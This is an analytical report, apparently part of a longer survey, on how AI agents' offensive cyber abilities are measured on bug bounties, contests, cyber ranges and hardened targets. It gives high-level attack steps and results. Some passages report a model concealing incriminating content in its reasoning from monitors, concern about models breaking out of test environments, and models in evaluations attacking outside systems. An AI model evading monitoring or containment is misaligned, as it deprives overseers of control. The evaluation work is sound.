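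Other organisations changed their rules. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates real harm, and tells researchers to check the output of any AI tool before submitting it. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) says, citing InfoWorld, that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, but this brief second-hand account doesn't explain which programmes the change affected.

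These changes make bounty results harder to compare over time. An agent's total can fall because a programme has closed or now requires stronger proof, even if the agent is as capable as before.

### Whether live events resist saturation

New tasks can still be too easy, as SRE-Bench's were for Astra. Scores in the AI vs. Humans competition reached the ceiling on its first weekend. Organisers have to make tasks hard enough for agents they haven't yet seen. Petrov and Volkov aimed for a 50% success rate, but four agents achieved 95%.

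Rankings can hide saturation or progress. If human teams start using the same models as the autonomous agents, an agent can improve a great deal and still come second. Palisade's estimate of how long a challenge takes humans has a similar problem. People who use AI will submit flags sooner, so a challenge that used to count as an hour's work will count as less.

Entering an unchanged older agent in every contest would help separate these effects. Palisade nearly did this with React&Plan, which solved 14 of 20 challenges in the first contest and 2 of 62 a week later. The tasks and the harness caused the drop, so a score in one contest was a very poor guide to the next.

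Real systems are harder to saturate because they don't have a fixed number of flaws. XBOW could keep finding flaws after it reached first place in the US ranking, but its rank could not improve. Agents also had room to improve on the university network, where the professionals found 49 distinct flaws and the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. But the university repaired the flaws before the study came out, so another agent would not face the same test. Lin and colleagues suggest building copies of such networks that researchers can run again. That would make the results repeatable, but the target would be simulated instead of live.

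## Simulated networks with a planted attack path

Evaluators can restore a cyber range, or simulated network, to its original state before each run, which they could not do with the live university network that Lin and colleagues used. Without a reset, agents can use what earlier attackers left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same system. The builders of a range also plant an attack path to a final goal, such as a confidential database, so they know an attacker can reach it.

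*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one server they found passwords stored as plain text, which they used to get into database servers deeper in the network and copy personal data out of 48 databases. The initial break-in would make a reasonable CTF task, but the task would end there. A range can also test lateral movement, the moving from machine to machine with stolen passwords that made up most of the attack.

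An agent on a range has to work out which passwords open which machines, remember hours later what it found at the start, and recover from mistakes and dead ends. In a replica of the Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 4 first took over a web server that gave it no further access, and had to go back and attack the other. A failed exploit matters more on a range than in a puzzle, because the agent never sees the machines behind the one it failed to enter. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix problems they caused.

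### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The security company SpecterOps designed and built AISI's two ranges. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps says that it bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' networks, and that each scenario has a known path to completion.

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company to steal data from a protected internal database. The network has four subnets, or separate sections, and roughly twenty machines, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range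 doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | none |
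| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Axios reported two complete runs for GPT-5.5 at the beginning of May 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported three later that month, without explaining the change. Either way, ten runs are too few to rank these models precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 completions in 10 runs, and 31% to 83% for 6. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the April one, since it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI notes that the improvement came from a new version of the same model, so a developer can improve a model's performance without announcing a release.

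In their early failures on Cooling Tower, both GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial control system, as The Decoder reports for GPT-5.5. These failures therefore don't show whether the models could attack the control system itself.

The seven-step range also remained unsolved for longer than the 32-step one. The number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty because its builders decide how much work counts as one step. For the same reason, a model that completes half the steps on The Last Ones hasn't necessarily done half the work.

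AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the cap it uses to estimate time horizons on its narrow tasks. Models kept making progress up to that limit, and AISI expects they would get further with more tokens. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so a test with a low cap would understate their lead over older ones.

The comparison with older models is less certain at high token budgets because AISI did fewer runs with them. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had no runs above 10 million. Part of any jump in a model's average just after 10 million tokens on AISI's chart may come from the smaller sample.

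### Average steps and complete attacks

The April version of Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it was the first model to complete a full run.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three runs it finished. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Its failed runs therefore got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did on average, though someone who saw only the overall averages would probably think the model reliably gets further into the network.

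A simple model helps to show how the two measures are related. Suppose every step has the same chance q of success and a run ends at the first failure. Then

chance of finishing = q³²

average steps = q + q² + … + q³²

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an attack succeeds. If q, the chance of completing each step, rises from 95% to 98%, the average number of steps completed rises from about 15 to 23, but the chance of finishing rises from 19% to 52%.

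The steps are probably not equally hard. In a simple model that assumes they are, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a 22% chance of finishing, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs, but it finished none. Under that model, this would happen about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that some later part of the range is much harder than the rest and stopped Opus 4.6.

The average number of steps completed is more useful for weaker models, because a model that goes from four steps to 12 has improved even if it still never finishes. Complete runs better show whether a model can carry out the whole attack without help. Neither directly measures harm, since an attacker who gets halfway may already have stolen something valuable. The point at which each run stopped would be more informative than either number, and AISI's chart partly shows this by giving the range between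 the best and worst runs.

### MHBench and the Incalmo layer

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, including the Equifax replica, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm that imitates the layout of real company networks. The agent has to steal files in ten of the 40 networks and gain root access to important machines in the other 30.

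The first tests ran existing agents on ten of the networks. PentestGPT and CAI made no progress, although both had done well on single machines or in contests. The best setup was a plain command line with a prompt that an expert had helped write. With Claude Sonnet 4, it stole some data from two of the ten networks.

To find out why the agents failed, Singer and colleagues compared logs from the plain harness with correct solutions. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant to the attack, such as trying to break into services with no weakness. The agents also carried out 6% to 41% of the tasks incorrectly. Even when they broke into a machine, their method of controlling it often stopped working further into the network. Their memory also filled up with useless detail. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file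 paths.

Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. It lets the model give general orders instead of typing commands. The five types of order are to scan a network, move to another machine, raise privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs carry out the orders, using ready-made exploits where needed. Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the agent has discovered and can suggest where to go next.

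The table compares Incalmo with the plain harness on all 40 networks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4, and each had five runs of up to 75 minutes per network.

| Result | Networks with Incalmo | Networks with the plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target taken in at least one run | 37 | 3 |
| At least one target taken in all five runs | 28 | 0 |
| Every target taken, counting all five runs together | 9 | 0 |

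The result of 37 out of 40 uses the most generous measure, which gives full credit for stealing one database out of 48. By the strictest measure in the table, Incalmo completed fewer than a quarter of the networks. Sometimes the model stopped after taking one target, although Incalmo could have shown that there were more paths to explore. The three networks where the model took nothing required scanning from outside and then again from inside, and it didn't seem to take into account that the second scan could reveal new machines.

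Both columns use the same model, so most of the difference between them comes from Incalmo's software. When Singer and colleagues replaced the five general orders with 19 simpler actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. When they restored the orders, even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 did well. They also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out its own orders in three of the networks. It failed in all three when it had to carry out every type of order, but it could succeed when it carried out only one type.

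Incalmo's results therefore show that models can plan an attack across a network when people have written the programs that carry it out. Those programs may have suited the benchmark unusually well. Anthropic said that Incalmo's developers had built some of the tools in an earlier version with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones.

Newer models rely on such software less. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax replica in two of five runs with only an ordinary command line. It recognised the known flaw at once and reproduced an existing exploit for it. But on five of the nine ranges in that test, the model could not make meaningful progress without the special toolkit. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in a simple harness with standard tools. An evaluator who tested only with Incalmo would have missed much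 of this progress, because models from 2024 already did well with it.

Training on published solutions might make MHBench less useful. Singer and colleagues have released the whole benchmark and warn that AI companies may train on it. They recommend adding new networks and keeping some private. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) points out that tests of this kind are expensive to build by hand, but an algorithm generated 30 of MHBench's 40 networks and could produce more.

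### PACEbench and its web firewalls

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds complications one at a time to see which ones stop an agent. All 32 tasks use known vulnerabilities and end with a flag. An agent solves a task if it gets the flag in any of five attempts.

| Group | Tasks | Set-up | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 17 | One vulnerable machine | 41.2% |
| Blended | 7 | Several machines, some of which may have no flaw | 26.3% |
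| Chained | 5 | Some machines that the agent can reach only through others | 26.7% |
| Defended | 3 | A vulnerable website behind a web firewall | 0% |

The scores are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.241 overall, the best of the seven models tested. The overall score weights the four groups at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The blended group is unusual among cyber benchmarks because it includes fully patched machines that an agent should learn to leave alone.

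The 31.6% that Liu and colleagues list for GPT-5-mini on the chained tasks looks wrong. It would make GPT-5-mini the best model in that group and raise its overall result to 0.244, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they report only 0.185. The numbers add up if GPT-5-mini scored 31.6% on the blended group and about 6.7% on the chained tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then be the only model to score more than a little on the chained tasks. Like the others, it often broke into the first machine but got no further.

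The effect of the harmless machines is also less clear than Liu and colleagues suggest. Several models could exploit one flaw on its own, but none could exploit it in a blended network, which they blame on the harmless machines around it. But by their definition, every machine in a blended network has a flaw, so the models may have been distracted by other real targets instead.

Web firewalls inspect the requests that a website receives and block those that look like attacks. Liu and colleagues put a website with a known flaw behind each of three common open-source firewalls, using the latest stable versions. No model got through any of the firewalls. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not crossed a "red line" in their ability to defeat standard defences.

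The firewall result is hard to interpret because these three tasks lack the main advantage of a planted path, a known solution. None of the firewalls had a publicly known vulnerability, so the agent had to discover a new way past each one. It may have missed a way through, or there may have been none to find within 150 steps. Testing the models on an older firewall with a known bypass would show whether they could do the easier version.

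None of the seven models is newer than 2025, and several were their makers' smaller or cheaper models. Some of the open models ran out of memory mid-task. The scores are a baseline for later models but don't show how a 2026 model would do against the same firewalls. The harness affected scores here too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues' own agent scored 65% higher overall than CAI did.

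### Private ranges at OpenAI and Irregular

On OpenAI's own cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. If the scenarios are independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A score of 12 out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 55% to 93%.

A range of this kind can show that a model carries out long attacks by itself. It is weak evidence for the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has reached the "Critical" level, because that level concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

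Irregular's CyScenarioBench is also private. Irregular studies real attacks and maps each one as an "attack tree", which shows the choices the attackers faced and what each step required. It then builds a new network around the tree, so that a model can't rely on published solutions. Some scenarios have simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and how cautious they are depends on their job. In others, the agent has to pick out a password from a recording of a meeting. The networks also include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions.

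Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It never solved the tenth, so its success rate on the other nine averaged about 66%.

Irregular tested the same two models on its single-skill Atomic Challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
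|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The scenarios separated the models much better than the isolated tasks did. Sol could already do most of the isolated tasks, leaving Astra little room to score higher. On the scenarios, Astra led by 32 points, which fits Irregular's argument that much of the difficulty of a real attack lies in combining the steps. But CyScenarioBench may not stay useful for long. A model that succeeded on the nine solved scenarios every time would score 90%, and Astra's score is already two-thirds of that.

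Evasion is the one skill that did not improve. GPT-5.5 had scored 54% on evasion, so the score has barely changed across three models, while scores on other cyber tests rose sharply. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two domains, so the two unsolved challenges must test evasion.

A flat average could mean that models are no better at avoiding detection than they were in the spring. It could also mean that a few challenges are very hard and the rest easy, in which case the average would barely move until a model solved one of the hard ones. Irregular doesn't publish results for each challenge, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

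Outsiders can't check any of the other results either. Irregular works with OpenAI on these tests, and it has an interest in showing that its benchmark measures something other benchmarks don't. It concedes that simulated networks can't fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour, and that its measure of how errors build up over a long attack is still coarse.

### Tests with active defenders

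The main objection to these results is that the networks are mostly undefended. AISI acknowledges that its own ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. It therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, and can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. MHBench also has no defenders.

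A defender could make a large difference because agents are noisy. An agent that spends more than half its effort on irrelevant attacks, as the plain harness did on MHBench, gives a security team many chances to notice it. On an undefended range, it can keep going until it runs out of tokens. The flat evasion scores also suggest that stealth has not improved along with other skills, though an isolated evasion task is easier to control than a long attack that someone is watching.

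*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on networks that were first undefended and then defended by AI agents. The networks included eight MHBench scenarios, practice networks from Hack The Box, and two commercial ranges with about 15 and 20 machines. The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

The benefit of an AI defender evidently depends a great deal on the network it protects, since results differed widely between the two commercial ranges. On one, which simulated a military intelligence network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in a 48-minute run. On the other, which simulated a company, the same defender made the attack take three times as long and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%, but could not stop the attack.

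Attackers used valid credentials every time they moved to another machine. The Equifax attackers used the same method, which is hard to detect because the login looks like an ordinary user's. The defenders made security mistakes, much as human teams do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* identifies the monitoring system as the most important factor in who wins.

These experiments probably understate what a good defence can do, because the defenders all used the same general prompt, not adapted to the network. But they may also overstate it, because a 48-minute run is much shorter than the 20 hours AISI estimates for a human attack on The Last Ones, and a patient attacker could wait or try something less obvious. The attackers were also no more capable than Opus 4.6, which never completed The Last Ones. Nobody has shown how the later version of Mythos Preview would do against the same defenders.

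The objection is weaker for organisations with poor defences in practice. According to Singer and colleagues, nobody at Equifax was watching the alerts that should have revealed the data theft. A range without defenders is a fair model of such a company. AISI also found that the skills its ranges test are useful on a real system. For less than £150 in tokens, a model discovered a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Nobody had planted that path, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

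Undefended ranges are losing their value for comparing the best models. After the April results, AISI predicted that the ranges would soon be too easy, and within weeks a model had completed both. AISI now plans to add monitoring, people or systems that respond during an attack, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. A simpler first step would be to count the alarms an agent sets off on the existing ranges, so that two models that both finish The Last Ones could get different scores if one set off fewer.

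Active defenders will make scores harder to compare over time, because an attacker's score depends on the strength of the defender. If evaluators upgrade the defender between tests, an attacker that has improved may score lower. They could keep an old defender for comparison, much as Palisade could enter an old agent in each new contest, but that may not be possible with commercial security products. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) points out that the leading products now contain AI components that make autonomous decisions users can't inspect. An evaluator can restore every machine on the range to its original state and still not know whether the product defending it will behave as it did in the last test.

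## Hardened and real targets with no planted flaw

By 2026 the strongest models found planted weaknesses so often that new tests based on such weaknesses soon became too easy. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on the company's own hard tasks, which required chaining several vulnerabilities and working out undocumented protocols, rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell from its evidence how models would perform against defended company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

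Irregular and AISI then both built tests without a planted flaw. Irregular presented FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and devices, in June 2026. AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network, on 1 December. Between those dates, OpenAI used a set called Sandbox Bench and a series of expert-led tests to help decide how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was.

### Testing without an answer key

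Without a planted flaw, evaluators have no known solution and have to guess the difficulty in advance. They can still check a success by hiding a flag that only a real break-in exposes. But a failure may mean only that there was no way in, so a success on these targets is more informative than a failure, whereas the opposite was true of the CTF suites.

A score on such a suite combines two unknown quantities:

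score = share of targets that can be broken × success rate on those targets

A score of 40% could mean that a model broke 40% of the targets in a suite where every target has a weakness, or 80% of the breakable targets in a suite where half are secure. The second result is much closer to the highest possible score, but an evaluator who sees only the 40% can't tell which one it is. Comparisons between models on the same targets are more reliable, because the share of breakable targets is the same for both. If one model scores twice as high as another, it broke twice as many targets, however many were breakable.

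Hunting for unknown bugs in public software has the same uncertainty and gives the evaluator less control. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* accepts such finds as strong evidence of ability but argues that they make a poor benchmark, because the results depend on timing, tools, luck and which software the operator picks. A bug may also be in code that real installations never run or that an attacker's input never reaches.

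### FrontierCyber's fixed goals and predicted difficulty

Irregular tests models on real targets under fixed conditions. Each challenge has an environment, such as a physical phone, a router, a database or an image library inside a service that processes files. The objective might be to read the phone's contacts or run code on a server, and a hidden flag or marker value proves that the model has achieved it. The configuration sets where the model starts, which tools and information it has, and how much time or how many tokens it can use, but the model chooses its own route. On one phone challenge, models surveyed the system's components, narrowed them down to a few candidates and reverse-engineered their code, much as a human researcher would.

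Irregular's earlier *Introducing SOLVE* presents a scale for rating how hard it is to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so that an evaluator can say which level a model solves consistently and where it struggles. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scale to whole operations.

FrontierCyber's challenges have no known solutions to rate, so Irregular predicts their difficulty from the target. It considers how readable and exposed the code is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably take. For a phone or other device, it starts with the score for the closest piece of software, such as the browser, and multiplies it by factors for the entry point, the objective and the device's settings. Irregular then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

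These predictions go out of date because an attack that used to require Elite skill can become routine once somebody publishes the technique, and a software update can make an easy target hard.

Some runs end with the model only partway into the target, so Irregular also plants markers to detect this. A phone's browser, for example, has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name and watches for that name in the model's reasoning. If it appears, the model has very probably got past the browser's limits, which points to an unknown flaw.

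The markers resemble AutoPenBench's milestones, but those were based on known solutions, while Irregular has to guess which steps an unforeseen solution might include. This particular marker also works only if the model writes down what it has learned. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which could make such markers less reliable.

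A program confirms full solutions by checking the flag. Experts review partial solutions and give separate credit for progress such as discovering a real vulnerability or building an exploit primitive. An AI agent helps read the logs, using criteria based on expert-graded examples, but it can't replace the flag check.

After the run, Irregular compares its predictions with the models' results and recalibrates the difficulty scores. This could become circular. If a challenge moved into the Elite band because models had failed it, their failure on Elite challenges would no longer be evidence. For Astra, Irregular reported results by predicted difficulty, which avoids the problem if it made the predictions before the run.

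### Astra and Sol on FrontierCyber

Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the suite.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| **All 226 challenges** | **34 solved (15%)** | **86 solved (38%)** |

If the two scores are independent, the overall gap is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Astra's lead doesn't come only from the easiest targets. If each percentage is the share of a difficulty band that the model solved, fewer than a third of the challenges can be Easy, and more than half of Astra's 86 solutions must be to Medium or Hard challenges.

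The difficulty predictions did less well. Both models scored higher on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's results were almost the same in all three lower bands. The totals are consistent with roughly 40 Easy, 100 Medium and 80 Hard challenges, though rounding makes these counts very uncertain. With bands of that size, Astra's 9-point difference between Medium and Hard is little more than one standard error, so it could be noise. But a useful difficulty scale should have produced a clear drop from Medium to Hard, and neither model's scores show one.

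The seven Elite challenges are too few to establish a limit. A score of 0 out of 7 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35% by Wilson's formula. If Elite challenges were no harder for Astra than Hard ones, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time. The Elite challenges are therefore probably harder, but some may have no solution.

The 86 solutions do not represent 86 new vulnerabilities, because some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with a known flaw that the model has to work out how to exploit. Irregular distinguishes these from challenges on current software but combines the two in its results for Astra.

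Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let Astra run its own code on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular's third example, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

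Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of successfully attacking fully hardened targets.

### OpenAI's Sandbox Bench and expert-led tests

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model at that level must be able either to develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

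Besides Irregular's evidence, OpenAI had results from Sandbox Bench, where Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges and Sol solved one. The 95% Wilson intervals (27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol) don't overlap, so the difference between the models is clear despite the small number of challenges. The software in the challenges resembles OpenAI's own, so the results are probably also relevant to whether the company could contain a model that tried to break out of its test environment.

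OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. It used a web file opened in the browser to escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

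These results are more serious than the browser exploit in FrontierCyber, where the sandbox was off. They also go beyond those of GPT-5.5, which had failed against hardened software a few months earlier. But a demonstration on two targets gives no success rate, and it is weak evidence that the model meets the "many" requirement in OpenAI's definition. That definition also excludes human intervention, so whether the result qualifies depends partly on how much the experts steered the model.

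The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular used the phrase "fully hardened" to describe a suite in which Astra failed most of the Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. Astra may be able to break some well-protected software but not the best-protected targets. Without an answer key, neither company can say how many of the targets Astra failed against were breakable.

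### How AISI built Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy tests more directly whether a model can carry out a complete attack, because the model gets a general goal and a whole network to break into. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose builders analysed the likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not plant a route in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026.

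The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. The range took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

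Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit risk assessments* describes the network in more detail, drawing on AISI's technical report. The network has three separate directories of accounts and machines, one for the company at large, one for managing its systems and one for research. Administrators work from a dedicated computer. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines checks for signs of attack.

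The model starts on a computer with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. It proves this by submitting the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can also use to log in. The hash serves as the flag, so AISI could check success automatically without a reference solution. The models received this goal but no hints, and had no internet access.

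### Results and caveats

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in many headlines refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that this run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took about three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

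By Wilson's formula, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI tested only this one, and more runs on it would not change that.

The models' methods struck AISI as much as the score did. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This behaviour fits the purpose of the design, which gave models no known route to follow.

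The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models skip the first step AISI had intended, which was breaking into outward-facing machines. They could instead disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly, including the servers that control logins. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The 23 successful runs therefore show what the Astra models can do once they can reach the internal network, but are not evidence that the models could have reached it in a correctly configured range.

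Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake doesn't explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models. Real companies also misconfigure routers, and nobody planted this error or noticed it before the tests. AISI still can't say how much harder the range would have been without it. For the next version, it plans to isolate the network better and test one starting position outside and one inside.

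The result is also limited because no people or AI systems respond to the attack, although Zero Energy's machines have automated protection. AISI had said in April that it aimed to simulate such a response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A median run of 15 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to step in, but the attack could finish before morning if an organisation doesn't watch its network at night.

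AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections that did not work well with the way it ran the simulated machines, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Its absence may matter a lot on a range where the goal is to obtain such a secret, though Credential Guard would not necessarily have blocked the models' routes. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onward.

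OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. In OpenAI's own tests, the version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests written to get around its restrictions. Safeguards would therefore make the attack harder to arrange, but refusals at that rate would not by themselves stop someone who kept trying.

Some differences from a real company could make Zero Energy harder instead. It has no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often find in large networks. It also lacks the cloud services most organisations rely on, along with their weaknesses and defences.

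### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI calls its findings conservative and says they "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", in the blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It says this because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and because the models' new behaviour suggests further abilities. This is a fair description of the models' skill, but it applies less well to the danger to a well-run company, because the router mistake, the missing responders and the disabled protections all made the attack easier.

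AISI also considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but progress still exceeded them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five months after a model first completed The Last Ones, solved a much harder range in every completed run.

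AISI's evaluation covered only the three OpenAI models, so Zero Energy can't yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but this evaluation didn't test Mythos Preview. AISI plans to test other companies' models next.

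Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

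These positions are consistent, because the networks most at risk have weak defences and no one monitoring them. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects openly downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the frontier by four to six months. Safeguards are much less of an obstacle on these models, because whoever downloads one controls how it runs.

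### Disclosure, changing targets and private results

A successful attack on real software reveals a flaw that could harm other people. Unlike in a CTF, the evaluator must then tell the software's maintainers and give them time to fix it. Irregular reports every zero-day it finds in this way and withholds the technical details while systems may still be vulnerable. OpenAI was likewise reporting the two zero-days that Astra used in the updated version of ExploitBench. Withholding details protects users, but readers have to take the most striking results on trust, at least for a while. Reporting the flaws adds to the work of maintainers who already have more reports than they can easily handle.

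Disclosing a flaw also makes the target less useful for later tests. Once the maintainers fix the flaw and publish it, an updated target no longer contains it, and a model attacking the old version may know about it from training. Over time, a suite on current software could lose the targets that models can break and keep the ones they can't, some of which may be secure. A better model could then score no higher than its predecessor.

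Irregular deals with this by dating its results. Each snapshot records the challenges, software versions, objectives, configurations and grading rules at a given time. A flaw may become public while the snapshot stays the same, so Irregular says that a June run of one model can't be compared with a September run of another on the same snapshot. Comparing a new model with an older one means running both at the same time, which costs more and requires the developer to keep the older model available. Scores from different dates can't form a continuous record like Cybench's.

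The tests also take a lot of work to build and run. FrontierCyber requires racks of physical devices, a way to reset each one, and experts to read the logs. Zero Energy took five months to prepare, while 12 runs use about $2,000 of tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

These evaluations also require containment. In August 2026, after models in evaluations attacked outside systems, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. AISI kept Zero Energy offline and separately monitored the models' actions to make sure they stayed inside it.

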